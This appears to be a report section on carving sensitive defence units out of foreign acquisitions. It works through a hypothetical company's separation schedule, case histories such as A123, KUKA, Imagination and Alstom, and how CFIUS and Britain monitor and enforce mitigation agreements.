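The camera business's patent licence is a licence-back, which lets one side keep using technology that the other side now owns. The licence itself reveals little, but the terms that often accompany it, such as technical help or a right to later improvements, can be dangerous. If the licence covers improvements, the defence unit might have to disclose every new sensor invention that could also be useful in a camera. Giving the patents to the camera business and licensing them to the defence unit would be worse, because the foreign owner could ask how the unit was using them or threaten to end the licence.

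A licence can also be temporary, like the one the CMA required in 2015 when Reckitt Benckiser bought K-Y, a brand of lubricant. The CMA's *Merger remedy evaluations* (2023) reports that the licensee launched a replacement brand in 2023 and treats this as a promising sign. Larkfield's camera designers could likewise design around the patents during a licence of a few years, and then the two businesses would have one less reason to deal with each other.

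One side may have no payroll system, IT help desk or warehouse on the day of the split, so the other provides them under a temporary transition services contract. This can expose sensitive information, since an IT administrator can often read files he has no reason to open. Engineering support is riskier, because a camera engineer who asks a former colleague for help with a fault may get an answer based on the sensor designs. The parties can reduce the risk by logging every request, raising the price each month and hiring an outside firm for any service that requires access to the defence unit's systems.

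These arrangements also tend to last. Cannon's customer contracts moved to the buyer in stages over three years, and on the Isle of Wight Rentokil was still doing the work when the evaluators reported. In another British case, the medical device company Stryker sold an ankle implant but kept making it while the buyer waited for European approval, so regulators continued to deal with Stryker about the implant.

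**Hiring restrictions.** The foreign group can promise not to recruit the sensor engineers for, say, two years. This delays the loss of knowledge but doesn't prevent it, and a narrow promise may not cover the group's affiliates or its use of consultants. Barring the engineers from working for a competitor would go further, but some places, including California, generally do not enforce such bans. A ban would also be unfair to an engineer whom the defence unit had laid off. A duty to keep secrets can last longer than either restriction, but breaches are hard to detect.

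**Return or destruction of copies.** Before closing, the camera unit should return or delete the sensor files it holds, and a company officer can certify that it has. The officer can vouch only for places that someone searched, and copies may survive in old emails, personal laptops, a supplier's files or records the company's lawyers must keep. If the camera unit misses a copy, the foreign group acquires it with the business.

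**Limits on resale.** Either part of the company can be sold again after scrutiny has ended. The electronics group could sell the camera business, with its patent licence, to a more worrying owner, or the American owner of the defence unit could sell it to a fund with foreign backers. A party can also regain what it gave up by buying the company that now owns it. Rentokil sold the MPCL package to ServiceMaster, which owned the pest control business Terminix. When Rentokil bought Terminix in 2022, it would have regained the package if the deal had included Terminix's British business. In line with Rentokil's undertakings to the CMA, the deal left out that business, which went to a private equity firm.

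Such limits do not always last. The CMA's *Strategic review of merger remedies 2025* proposed to release 35 divestiture remedies that were over ten years old and whose only important remaining requirement was to keep the businesses apart. In January 2026, LexisNexis' *UK and EU competition update* reported that 37 merger remedies had been revoked. A market may change enough in ten years to justify this, but the military may use a sensor for much longer.

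### Larkfield's schedule

Suppose that an American sensor maker buys the original Larkfield company, with the defence unit inside it, on 30 June 2027. The next day, the electronics group buys a new company that holds the camera business. The parties might agree on this schedule:

| Asset | Destination | Remaining link | Date the link ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and factory sites | Laboratory to the sensor maker, factory to the electronics group | Shared gate and power supply | 31 December 2027 |
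| Test chamber | Sensor maker | Defence staff test cameras for the factory | 30 June 2028 |
| Patents | Sensor maker | Licence for factory cameras | 2040, when the last patent expires |
| Unpublished sensor designs | Sensor maker | Copies in the camera unit's files | 30 June 2027, before the camera sale closes |
| Image-processing code | Both, with sensor modules removed from the factory's copy | Defence engineers fix faults in the factory's copy | 30 June 2028 |
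| Customer records and test images | Divided by customer and subject | Some factory records on Larkfield's old servers | 31 December 2027 |
| Sensor engineers | Sensor maker | Contact with former colleagues, with a ban on recruitment by the group | Ban ends 30 June 2029 |
| Camera engineers | Electronics group | What some of them remember about the sensors | No end date |
| Military contracts | Sensor maker, in the original company | Lenses from the camera factory | 30 June 2029, once another supplier qualifies |
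| Factory customers' contracts | Electronics group | Original company bills customers that have not yet consented | 31 March 2028 |

The patent licence lasts longest of the links that have an end date, but it does little harm if it includes no technical help. The lens supply deserves more attention because, for two years, a factory owned by the foreign group would make parts for military sensors, and the group could learn from the orders how many sensors the military was buying and how precise the lenses had to be. The parties could shorten this period by building up a stock of lenses before closing, or they could order the lenses through an intermediary. They can't set an end date for what the camera engineers remember. Larkfield could offer the engineer who moved from sensors to cameras a job in the defence unit, but she could refuse.

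### How separated businesses have fared

The FTC (2017) examined all 89 merger orders it issued between 2006 and 2012, some of them as detailed case studies, and concluded that its process was generally effective. Every buyer of an ongoing business succeeded, as did most buyers of selected assets. According to Hughes Hubbard's *FTC Issues Report Confirming the Effectiveness of Its Own Merger Remedies* (2017), close to 20% of the orders in the case studies failed to maintain or restore competition. The FTC was judging its own work, and the law firm notes that the study period excludes two later orders, in deals involving Hertz and Albertsons, where the buyers of the divested assets went bankrupt within a year.

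The European Commission has also studied its merger remedies. vLex's *Merger Control* reports that, of 96 remedies in 40 cases, 57% were effective, 24% partly effective and 7% ineffective. These figures combine all types of remedy, so they do not show how carve-outs compare with sales of whole businesses.

The British cases allow a rough comparison. Holchem, a cleaning chemicals maker, was the only whole business sold, and it carried on much as before with little help from its new owner. Electro Rent's buyer also did well, but it had bought its equipment at a large discount and said it could not have charged competitive prices if it had paid full price. A larger American company later bought the buyer, which probably solved the problem, though nobody had planned that. Both of Rentokil's packages lost money. Stryker's ankle implant lost market share, at least partly because of a safety notice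 that American regulators issued a few months after the sale.

The four carve-outs are too few to calculate a success rate. They are also hard cases, because the CMA chose the ones that least resembled standalone businesses among its divestitures since 2018. The CMA still prefers whole businesses to be sold. JD Supra's *A more flexible approach?* explains that the CMA's latest guidance, from December 2025, allows carve-outs if the parties provide clear evidence and reduce the risks, for instance with an upfront buyer.

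Evidence from competition remedies suggests that the survival of Larkfield's defence unit would depend heavily on how much it shares with the camera factory and on whether its new owner can replace what it loses. This evidence may overstate the danger, because the seller in a competition remedy usually competes with the business it sold and may benefit if that business does badly, whereas the camera business would not compete with the sensors.

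The same evidence doesn't show whether secrets leaked. The British evaluators interviewed buyers, customers and competitors and looked at later developments in the market. If the electronics group had copied Larkfield's sensors, this evidence would not necessarily reveal it, and the defence unit could win contracts for years without anyone noticing. Helping the separated business succeed can also conflict with protecting secrets. When Ecolab sold Holchem during the first Covid lockdown, it sensibly lent the buyer part of the money, which the buyer repaid within a year. But if the foreign group lent money to the owner of Larkfield's defence unit, it would have some influence over the company that holds the secrets. Each month of engineering support from one half of Larkfield would likewise help the other, but it would also keep their staff in contact for another month.

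### Measures that divide assets and measures that restrict conduct

Competition authorities usually prefer remedies that change ownership. Boyce (2025), in *Behavioral remedies remain out of fashion at EU merger watchdog*, reports that the European Commission approved nine mergers with commitments in 2025, all of which involved selling assets. A&O Shearman's *Back on track* counts ten American settlements in the same year, seven of which used only structural measures.

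Part of the reason is that promises about conduct are difficult to police. A 2025 EU study of remedies for companies that had broken competition rules, excluding mergers, covered 108 decisions from 2003 to 2022 and examined 12 in depth (Kar, Dewald and Noelanders, *Key Findings From EU Report On Antitrust Remedies*, 2025). Companies had fully implemented most of the remedies, but fewer than half were effective (Simmons & Simmons, *EC study advocates for faster and more efficient EU antitrust remedies*, 2025). Remedies that included a structural element, such as the transfer of a licence, did better than those that only restricted conduct, though *Fixing the Fix* (Kluwer Competition Law Blog, 2025) describes their results as mixed.

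The 17 examples of mitigation measures that CFIUS gives for 2025 mostly restrict conduct:

| Effect | Measures |
|---|---|
| Changes who owns an asset | Divestiture of all or part of the US business |
| Can keep assets or systems apart without a sale | Limits on transferring intellectual property, trade secrets, assets or technical information; segregated computer networks |
| Restricts conduct | The other 14, including rules on who may have access, visit, hold certain jobs or supply products; limits on communication with the investor; security committees and voting trusts; approval before the investor increases its stake; assurances of supply |

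A separate CFIUS page on common mitigation terms lists six areas, such as governance, access controls and audits, and none involves selling anything. Neither list includes licence-backs or the destruction of copies, though CFIUS may still require them in individual agreements.

CFIUS emphasizes conduct partly because, in most mitigated deals, the foreign investor ends up owning the sensitive business or a share of it, so the conditions have to govern what the investor does. A carve-out needs some of the same conditions until the two businesses are fully separated. While the camera factory keeps records on Larkfield's old servers, the businesses need segregated networks. While the factory makes lenses for the sensors, they need rules on who may visit and what the engineers may discuss. On Larkfield's schedule, the network rules could end in December 2027 and the rules on visits and discussions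 in June 2029.

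## What happened in technology deals where assets were carved out?

Security reviews led to carve-outs even before Congress put CFIUS's review into law. In 1987, the Defense Department objected to a French company's plan to buy the computer division of an American multinational because the division did classified work. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS)* (2020), the purchase went ahead after the classified contracts were transferred back to the American parent. Later carve-outs also had to separate laboratories, engineers and patents, and enough years have passed to see where those ended up.

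### A123 and Wanxiang

A123 Systems, a Massachusetts company, made lithium-ion batteries for electric cars, power grids and the military. It went bankrupt in October 2012, after receiving more than $130 million of a $249 million grant from the Department of Energy. Wanxiang, a Chinese car-parts group, won most of the company at auction with a $256.6 million bid, beating a joint offer from Johnson Controls of Milwaukee and the Japanese firm NEC (Skadden, 2013). Skadden is the law firm that represented A123 before CFIUS.

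Dozens of members of Congress objected to Wanxiang's purchase of A123. As Chase reported in *Wanxiang says panel approves A123 sale* (2013), Representative Marsha Blackburn feared that battery technology used in drones and Navy SEAL vehicles would reach the Chinese government. The sellers had already separated out A123's government business in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and the bankruptcy court approved its sale to Navitas Systems, an Illinois battery company, for $2.25 million. That was less than 1% of the total price, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *The Dog that Didn't Bark* (2013). The law firm thought the parties had probably separated the unit to ease CFIUS approval, but could not tell whether officials had suggested it.

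Navitas got a laboratory, military contracts and the patents of A123's government unit. According to the National Law Review, it also got 11 engineers from A123's automotive business and the right to buy cells and components from A123. About 40 of A123's 1,300 employees were to stay on in Michigan under Navitas, according to the news site Talking Points Memo. Navitas Systems (2013) reported that everyone at Ann Arbor who received an offer accepted it.

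The unit was easier to separate because much of it had been an independent company, the University of Michigan spin-off T/J Technologies, until A123 bought it in 2006. Freed, a reporter for AnnArbor.com, found that almost 20 of the office's engineers had been doing battery research in the city since before the acquisition.

Wanxiang got the rest of A123. Electronic Specifier's *A123 Systems LLC Completes Acquisition of Substantially All Non-Government Business Assets* (2013) lists the automotive, grid and commercial businesses with their technology and products, sites in three American states, and factories in China. Wanxiang also got A123's main battery chemistry, sold as Nanophosphate. Navitas said its new scientists would keep developing the same chemistry for the military. The carve-out therefore kept the defence projects and the people who ran them away from Wanxiang, but most of the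 underlying technology had both civilian and military uses and went to both buyers. Representative Bill Huizenga complained about this at the time.

Blackburn had also asked whether Navitas could make military-grade batteries without Wanxiang's help. A year later, Navitas Systems (2014) announced a three-year agreement that made it the exclusive supplier of A123's cells and battery systems to the US military and government. Customers had asked for these products, and A123 was still making them in Michigan, now under Chinese ownership. So Blackburn's concern was valid, at least for those products. Navitas said the agreement was meant to support the "supply chain and technology transfer", as the government had requested when it approved the acquisition.

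If that account is right, officials knew that the unit depended on the factory and put an American company between the two. This kept the batteries coming, but, as with Larkfield's lenses, the factory's owner could still learn roughly how many the government was buying. It is unclear what "technology transfer" covered, or whether the conditions barred Wanxiang from receiving technical data on military products, which Blackburn had also asked about. The Treasury would not confirm that CFIUS had cleared the deal.

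Both halves of the business survived the carve-out. East Penn, a family-owned battery maker in Pennsylvania, bought Navitas, the excluded half, in August 2019 (Wescoe, *East Penn acquires Michigan lithium battery maker*, 2019). It kept the managers and both Ann Arbor sites. By February 2026, Navitas Systems (2026) described itself as a manufacturer of lithium cells and of rugged battery systems for military and other customers, so the excluded half now has its own production, though this took years.

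A123 also grew. S&P Global reported that the company expected to grow by 50% in 2015 and was using funding from its parent to raise output at its two Michigan plants from 3.3 million cells to 4.3 million. In February 2026, Wanxiang A123 (2026) presented a new semi-solid battery cell for energy storage, with data centres among the intended customers. The two companies' announcements show that both businesses survived the split, but they would not reveal a leak of military designs.

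### KUKA and Midea

In 2016 Midea, a Chinese home appliance maker, offered €4.5 billion for the German robot maker KUKA. German politicians worried about losing a national champion, while the American concern centred on a KUKA unit in Michigan that built automated equipment for assembling aircraft. The unit's customers included Boeing, Bell and Gulfstream, and some of its work was for defence.

Freshfields' *Midea-Kuka* (2024), an account by Midea's lawyers, explains why the unit had to be carved out. It was registered under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the US rules on arms exports, and sanctions dating from the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989 prohibit Chinese ownership of registered companies. If so, ring-fencing the unit would not have solved the problem, because Midea would still have owned it. Midea needed clearance from CFIUS and the State Department office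 that administers the arms rules.

KUKA put the aerospace business into a subsidiary and on 15 December 2016 announced its sale to Advanced Integration Technology (AIT), a Texas company that builds factory equipment for the aerospace industry. KUKA's *Sale of Systems US-Aerospace-Business* (2016) describes the sale as a "crucial prerequisite" for the American approvals. In a second announcement that day, KUKA (2016) said the two sides had agreed to keep the price confidential. According to AIT's *AIT to Acquire KUKA Systems Aerospace North America* (2016), the unit's senior managers would stay.

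U.S. authorities cleared the takeover two weeks later, on 29 December, leaving Midea with 94.55% of the votes, according to Fox Business' *China's Midea receives U.S. green light for Kuka takeover* (2016). Midea completed the purchase on 6 January 2017. AIT's purchase of the one unit Midea could not own closed in early April, about three months later, according to AIT's bankers at Houlihan Lokey.

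Freshfields mentions a fallback for such a gap, a "trust-based warehousing mechanism" in which a trust would hold the unit if the sale had not gone through by the deadline for paying KUKA's shareholders. The firm does not state whether the parties used it, but the dates suggest that they did or that officials accepted some other temporary arrangement.

Losing the aerospace unit had little effect on KUKA as a whole. KUKA (2018) reported that orders at its Systems division fell 7% in 2017, to €1,530.2 million, because it could not replace the aerospace orders, though it added that the division's orders vary a lot from year to year. Revenue for the whole group rose 18%. Much less is public about how the unit did after the sale, because its orders no longer appeared in KUKA's accounts and its buyer, AIT, belonged to the investment firm Onex.

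The separation of KUKA's US aerospace unit also lasted longer than some of the promises Midea made in Germany. To win over KUKA's managers and German politicians, Midea had agreed to keep the company's management independent and its shares on the stock exchange. In 2022 Midea bought out the remaining shareholders and KUKA left the exchange. The buyout did not affect the aerospace unit, which already belonged to another owner.

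### Imagination and MIPS

Imagination, the British company that Canyon Bridge bought without MIPS, designed graphics processors that other firms built into their chips. It had bought MIPS, a Californian designer of general-purpose processors, in 2013. In April 2017 Apple, which provided about half of Imagination's revenue, announced that it would stop using Imagination's designs, and Imagination's share price collapsed. Imagination put MIPS up for sale in May and the rest of the company soon after.

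On 22 September 2017, Canyon Bridge agreed to buy Imagination for £550 million. Its money came almost entirely from China Reform, a Chinese state investment company, and President Trump had blocked Canyon Bridge's bid for Lattice nine days earlier. Imagination sold MIPS separately to Tallwood Venture Capital, a Californian fund, for $65 million. Imagination had wanted to sell MIPS before Canyon Bridge made its bid, so American security review was not the only reason for the split, though it was surely a reason to finish the MIPS sale first.

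The parties to the Imagination sale chose which assets to carve out by jurisdiction. MIPS was an ageing design that had lost most of its market to the British company Arm, and Chinese chip designers such as Loongson and Ingenic had licensed it for years. Imagination's graphics technology was arguably more valuable, but it went to the Chinese buyer because it was British. Britain had not yet passed its National Security and Investment Act 2021, which lets ministers call in only deals completed since November 2020.

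In 2018 MIPS passed from Tallwood to Wave Computing, a Californian AI chip developer in which Tallwood was an investor. Wave gave a Shanghai company, CIP United, the exclusive right to license MIPS technology in mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau. CIP United later got into a legal dispute with Loongson, another Chinese company, over Loongson's use of MIPS. MIPS had been carved out of the earlier deal partly because the buyer was Chinese.

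Wave went bankrupt in 2020. It emerged the next year as MIPS, again backed by Tallwood, and moved its new products to RISC-V, an open standard that any company may use. In 2025 the chipmaker GlobalFoundries bought it. GlobalFoundries is American, but its majority owner is Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund.

The separation kept Canyon Bridge from owning MIPS in 2017, as required, but put no visible limit on what later owners could do with the technology. CIP United's exclusive regional licence gave it much of an owner's commercial control within China, though it could not sell MIPS or control MIPS's work outside China. If American officials had thought MIPS sensitive enough to keep out of China, they would have needed export controls or limits on later licences as well as an American buyer.

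Imagination itself fared worse. In April 2020 China Reform tried to put four of its representatives on the board, but dropped the plan after British ministers and members of Parliament intervened. The chief executive, Ron Black, left and later took the company to an employment tribunal, claiming it had dismissed him for objecting to the Chinese plans. A parliamentary committee questioned Canyon Bridge about who controlled the fund. Canyon Bridge maintained that China Reform was a passive investor, which is hard to reconcile with its attempt to fill four board seats.

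Imagination also licensed its designs to Chinese makers of graphics chips. In 2020 it announced that the chip company Innosilicon had chosen its designs for a graphics processor. In 2024 UK-China Transparency, a British research group, alleged that some of these licences had passed on much more know-how than an ordinary product licence would. It named Moore Threads, which the US had put on its export blacklist in 2023, among the customers. Imagination denied that it had done deals to help China Reform or the Chinese military.

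The allegations are disputed, and a British-owned Imagination might also have sold licences to Chinese customers, who were an important market for it. But nothing within the British company was carved out, so the deal can't show whether a carve-out there would have worked. The only binding condition covered the American business, the part the buyer could most easily do without.

### Alstom's turbine patents

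France took a different approach in 2014, when General Electric (GE) bid for the energy business of Alstom, a French engineering group. The government was worried about Arabelle, the large steam turbine that drives the generators in France's newest nuclear power stations. That May, ministers extended the foreign investment rules to cover energy, which gave them the power to block the deal.

A month later GE agreed to new terms. The nuclear turbine business went into a joint venture between GE and Alstom, in which the French state had a special share with veto rights. The turbine's patents and other intellectual property went to a separate company, wholly owned by the state, which licensed them to the joint venture. GE completed the purchase in November 2015.

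GE got the factory at Belfort, the engineers and the turbine maintenance contracts, while the state held the legal rights to the design. This was a licence-back that favoured the government. If GE had tried to stop making turbines for French reactors, the state could in principle have licensed the design to another company, but that company would have needed a factory and people who knew how to build the largest turbines in the world.

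In February 2022 President Macron announced in Belfort that EDF, the state-controlled electricity company, would buy most of GE's nuclear turbine business. EDF completed the purchase in May 2024. France was planning new reactors by then and wanted control of production, which the patents had not given it. The patents may still have been useful, because GE could not sell the design to anyone else over the state's objection, which presumably strengthened EDF's position in the price negotiations.

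### Deals that a separation did not save

**3Com.** In 2007 the American private equity firm Bain Capital agreed to buy 3Com, an American maker of networking equipment, for $2.2 billion. Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, was to take a 16.5% stake. 3Com's TippingPoint unit made systems that detect and block attacks on computer networks, and the Defense Department used them. The companies offered to sell TippingPoint but still could not agree on terms with CFIUS. They withdrew their notice in February 2008, and the deal collapsed the following month.

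TippingPoint seemed like a good candidate for a carve-out because it had its own products and customers and had been an independent company until 3Com bought it for about $430 million in 2005. CFIUS did not publish its reasons, but the most likely explanation is that removing TippingPoint reduced only the vulnerability in that business. Government agencies also used other 3Com equipment, and American officials saw Huawei as the threat.

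Hewlett-Packard bought all of 3Com in 2010. It later agreed to sell TippingPoint to Trend Micro, a Japanese security company. It also sold 51% of H3C, the Chinese business that 3Com had once shared with Huawei, to a group linked to Tsinghua University in Beijing. Parts of 3Com therefore did end up with separate foreign owners, one of them Chinese, but the American network business did not.

**Aixtron**, a German company, makes machines that deposit thin layers of semiconductor material, including gallium nitride, which is used in LEDs and military radar. In 2016 Fujian Grand Chip, a Chinese investment fund, offered about €670 million for the company. The German government approved the purchase, then withdrew its approval in October. On 2 December President Obama prohibited the purchase of Aixtron's American business, which was mainly a California subsidiary with a small share of the company's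 staff.

A carve-out looked possible because the order did not forbid Grand Chip to buy Aixtron without its American business, but that business was hard to separate from the rest. According to Simpson Thacher's *Report from Washington* (2016), the prohibition covered assets outside the United States if Aixtron used them in, or owned them for the benefit of, its American activities. These could include patents and designs in Germany that the California office relied on, and Aixtron could hardly sell those and remain the company Grand Chip wanted.

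In its explanation, the Treasury also attributed the risk partly to the military uses of Aixtron's whole body of technical knowledge, to which the American business had contributed. Engineers in Germany would have kept that knowledge even if the California office were sold. Grand Chip let its offer lapse within a week of the order.

In 2017 Aixtron agreed to sell its Californian product line for memory chips to Eugene Technology of South Korea. The line was easy to separate, but it had not been the Treasury's main concern.

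**Velan.** In February 2023 Flowserve, a Texan maker of pumps and valves, agreed to buy the Canadian valve maker Velan for about $245 million, including debt. Velan's two French subsidiaries, Segault and Velan SAS, supplied valves for France's nuclear power stations and nuclear submarines. France's economy ministry refused approval in October, and Flowserve abandoned the whole deal, including Velan's businesses outside France. Although the US is a French ally, American ownership might have made the submarine parts subject to American export rules.

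The ministry could have required the sale of the French units to another owner as a condition of approval, but no such sale was ready in 2023. In January 2025 Velan agreed to sell both units for a little over €190 million to Framatome, a nuclear engineering company majority-owned by EDF, and the sale closed that March.

The price helps to explain why nobody carved the units out earlier. It was not far below what Flowserve had agreed to pay for all of Velan, although the two prices were set two years apart and include different debts. Without its French subsidiaries, Velan would have been a much smaller company. A carve-out might still have been possible, with Flowserve paying less and Framatome buying the French units, but Flowserve would have had to negotiate a new deal with Velan's controlling family, Framatome and the French government all at once.

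### What the completed deals had in common

| Deal | Unit in question | Size | Owner found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanxiang and A123 | Government battery business | Under 1% of the price | Before clearance |
| Midea and KUKA | US aerospace unit | Price confidential | Two weeks before US clearance |
| Canyon Bridge and Imagination | MIPS | About 9% of what Canyon Bridge paid for the rest | With the main deal |
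| GE and Alstom | Nuclear turbine patents | No separate price known | The state took them as part of the deal |
| Huawei, Bain and 3Com | TippingPoint | About a fifth of the price, at its 2005 value | After the deal failed |
| Grand Chip and Aixtron | US business | Small share of staff | One product line, after the deal failed |
| Flowserve and Velan | French valve units | Most of the price, at their 2025 value | More than a year after the refusal |

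In the three American cases that closed, the excluded unit was small enough that the buyer still wanted the deal without it. Wanxiang wanted car batteries, and Midea wanted robots. Another company was also already lined up to take each excluded unit, so officials could assess that company instead of trusting the seller to find one.

The third common feature is that the carved-out units shared few engineers with the rest of their companies. A123's Ann Arbor laboratory and MIPS had both been independent companies a few years earlier, with their own staff and designs. KUKA's unit needed some reorganisation before the sale, and public accounts do not show how many people it shared with KUKA's other American operations. Even at A123 the separation was imperfect, since Navitas had to hire 11 engineers from the automotive side to get the skills it needed.

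A separable unit is not enough for a deal to succeed. TippingPoint was about as easy to detach as MIPS, but the deal failed anyway, probably because American officials did not want Huawei in the rest of 3Com. With Wanxiang, they seem to have accepted the buyer for everything except the defence work. Whether the buyer is acceptable comes before the question of which assets to carve out, and it may explain more of the results than the size of the unit does.

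Alstom fits the pattern least. The turbine was close to the centre of what GE was buying, and the engineers stayed with the business. The deal closed because the state took the legal rights and left the operations to GE. EDF had to buy those operations nine years after GE completed its purchase.

In all four completed deals, the separation was settled, or nearly settled in KUKA's case, before the foreign buyer took over. Officials therefore did not have to force a sale after closing, as they did with Newport Wafer Fab and the chip business of the American company Emcore.

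Seven deals are too few to support a general rule, and they are not a random sample. They are public because the companies had listed shares or because a bankruptcy judge or a president was involved. Like CFIUS's figures, they leave out companies that quietly separated a sensitive unit before filing. They also leave out deals whose buyers walked away after a private warning.

The evidence is also stronger for some points than others. Outsiders can check who owned what and when, and the price in A123's case. But the only source for the government's request for a supply agreement is Navitas, and the source for KUKA's trust is the buyer's lawyers, who were advertising their work. Any CFIUS agreements remain confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether Wanxiang promised to stay away from the engineers in Ann Arbor, or whether an official ever visited to check.

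## Who checks that the separation holds, and what happens when it does not?

Larkfield's schedule depends on promises that outsiders cannot easily check, such as the camera unit's promise to delete the sensor files. In the United States, the companies themselves and the people they pay do most of the checking. Officials approve the checkers, read their reports and visit from time to time.

### The people who check

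When CFIUS adopts a mitigation agreement, the Treasury assigns at least one member agency to monitor it, and since 2019 the Treasury has also assigned itself. For Larkfield, the Defense Department would be the natural choice because it buys the sensors. By law, the agencies must have a compliance plan that covers who is responsible, how and how often they will check, whether an outside firm will help, and what they will do if the companies don't cooperate.

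The fullest public account of the checks is *Foreign Investment in the U.S.* (2024) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO read 19 agreements, too few to represent the rest. Of the 19, 17 required the company to hire or appoint particular people, 16 let officials enter and inspect, 11 required written policies, and eight required an outside firm.

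The most important of these people is usually the security officer, who works at the company, monitors daily compliance and reports breaches. The agencies interview and approve the candidate. One agreement gave the company 14 days to nominate a US citizen who lived in the country, had no other nationality and could qualify for a Secret-level clearance. Some companies also have a security director on the board. At Larkfield, the officer would work in the camera factory, because the foreign owner would be there, and would log each request for help from the defence engineers.

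A third-party auditor reviews a set period and judges whether the company kept to its terms. A third-party monitor works alongside the company and reports to the agencies throughout. The company pays both, which gives them a reason to be lenient. The agencies can reject a candidate, and the conditions CFIUS set in 2025 include rules to prevent or disclose conflicts of interest. The checker may also have a financial stake in the business, as Oracle does at TikTok.

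Officials also visit sites, usually after agreeing on an agenda with the company. They inspect records and computer systems, test who can open which doors and files, and interview managers and ordinary staff. They often bring specialists, such as Navy engineers or Army chemists. Visits arranged in advance work well for finding badly designed systems, but they would give a company time to hide something if it wanted to.

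Companies must report actual or suspected breaches themselves, and the arrangement relies on their doing so. Colin Costello, a Freshfields lawyer who represented the intelligence agencies at CFIUS until 2020, told MLex (2026) that most violations are self-reported.

### When the checks can stop

Officials told GAO that mitigation agreements generally have no end date. CFIUS's members have now agreed to consider every two years whether to terminate them. Most agreements for abandoned deals do have a natural end, such as the day the buyer gives up its last interest.

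The checks might end as follows after a complete carve-out and after Larkfield's, which leaves several links in place:

| Check | After a complete carve-out | At Larkfield |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of the defence unit's new owner | Ends with the sale | Ends 30 June 2027 |
| Certificate that the camera unit has deleted the sensor files | Given once | Given before the camera sale closes, with an audit afterwards |
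| Third-party monitor | Not needed | Until 30 June 2028, when the engineers stop sharing the test chamber and code |
| Security officer and site visits | Not needed | Until 30 June 2029, when the lens supply and the recruitment ban end |
| Breach reports and penalties | End with the agreement | Until 2040, when the last patent expires |
| Power to reopen the review | Remains if the parties misled CFIUS | Remains if they misled CFIUS or seriously broke the agreement |

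The patent licence would keep the agreement in force for 11 years after everything else had ended, though checking it might take little more than a yearly certificate and an occasional inspection of the group's products. The last row has no end date because clearance protects only parties that told the truth. If Larkfield's owners had knowingly left a shared sensor module off the inventory, CFIUS could reopen its review of the deal years later.

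### From a breach to a penalty

The monitoring agencies first establish the facts, and may send the company a letter describing the suspected breach. They then usually agree on a remediation plan with the company, even if they are also considering a fine. The plan might require more training or tighter internal controls. After one serious breach, the Defense Department had the company hire an outside auditor to assess the extent of the damage, and asked it to preserve its records.

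The whole committee must agree to a fine. Members weigh whether the breach could harm national security, how quickly the company disclosed it and how well it cooperated. The company can ask them to reconsider. CFIUS can also seek a court injunction, or require the offender to file its covered deals for the next five years.

Reopening the review is reserved for breaches that no other enforcement tool can adequately address. The second review can end differently from the first, so a buyer that was cleared with conditions could face a presidential order to sell.

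Until late 2024, the maximum fine for breaking an agreement was $250,000 per violation or the value of the deal, whichever was greater. A rule that took effect on 26 December 2024 raised the fixed amount to $5 million. It also allows a fine up to the value of the offender's interest in the American business at the time of the deal or the breach, whichever is higher. The rule raises the maximum most for small deals and for businesses that have grown. The maximum for a $3 million purchase rose from $3 million to at least $5 million, while for a $500 million purchase it stayed at $500 million unless the stake had since gained value.

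### The enforcement record

CFIUS had announced only two penalties in almost 50 years before 2023, when it imposed four, according to Export Compliance Daily's *CFIUS Issued Record-Setting 4 Penalties Last Year, Opened Other Probes* (2024). The first of those two, in 2018, was $1 million for repeated breaches that included missing security policies and inadequate reports. In 2024 there were five penalties and 79 site visits, according to the law firm Wiley Rein.

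The largest of the 2024 fines was $60 million, against the phone company T-Mobile, whose main owner is German. T-Mobile had failed to prevent unauthorised access to sensitive data and had reported some of the incidents late. Another fine, of $8.5 million, came after a company's majority shareholders schemed to remove all its independent directors. This left vacant the post of security director, whose job was to watch those shareholders.

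CFIUS terminated 23 agreements in 2025, compared with 25 in 2024. Its agencies made 40 site visits in 2025, about half as many as the year before. That is roughly one visit for every six of the 234 agreements and conditions in force at the end of the year. Officials choose which sites to visit based on risk, complexity and the company's past compliance, so they visit some companies far more often than others.

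MLex links the fall in visits to the Trump administration's dislike of long-running agreements, but also calculates that the average for 2021 to 2025, leaving out 2024, was 39, which suggests that 2024 was the exception. Government funding also lapsed, and CFIUS reports that this left its member agencies short of staff, which may have prevented some visits. The figures can't separate the effect of a policy change from that of a staff shortage.

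CFIUS mentions no fines in its account of enforcement in 2025, though it does not say outright that it imposed none. It reports two formal findings that companies had failed to make a mandatory filing, and notes that many breaches never lead to a penalty. Costello expects little difference between the Biden and Trump administrations in how they punish violations. For now, the lack of reported fines could mean better compliance, unfinished cases or less scrutiny.

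### The GAO's audit

The number of active agreements grew from about five in 2000 to almost 230 in 2022. GAO found that the agencies had added staff, and that the Defense Department aimed to give each case officer about 15 agreements. But CFIUS had no documented process for deciding on enforcement. Officials from the monitoring agencies said the lack of one made it hard to reach consensus, used up staff time and delayed the response to some violations.

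Treasury officials also had trouble counting violations, because agencies kept records differently and one self-reported incident could turn out to be several breaches or none. The officials described most breaches as minor, such as a late report. Without a consistent count, though, neither Congress nor the public can tell what share of companies comply with their agreements.

GAO made five recommendations, and the Treasury accepted them all. GAO lists three as implemented: the process for reviewing old agreements, written objectives for the larger monitoring staff, and regular meetings between agencies about staffing. The recommendation for a documented enforcement process remains open. By April 2025 the Treasury had a draft, but the other members had not yet agreed to it. The analysis of whether the Treasury has enough monitoring staff is also unfinished.

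A 2018 GAO audit found that the Defense Department faced several challenges in monitoring these agreements. In August 2025 the Senate Banking Committee (2025) published a letter asking GAO to look again at whether compliance monitoring works, including whether agencies have the staff and powers they need.

### Britain and the Newport Wafer Fab

British penalties look harsher on paper than American ones. Breaking an interim or final order under the National Security and Investment Act is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. The government can instead impose a civil fine of up to £10 million or 5% of the business's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a large group that buys a small company, this fine could far exceed the value of the deal, which usually limits an American fine.

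Much less is public about how Britain checks compliance. A minister must keep each order under review, and can demand information and require audits. Unlike CFIUS, the government does not give the number of inspections in its annual reports on the Act, and the reports for the Act's first years record no penalties. This may be because many orders are recent, or because most British conditions concern a few companies that already deal with the government.

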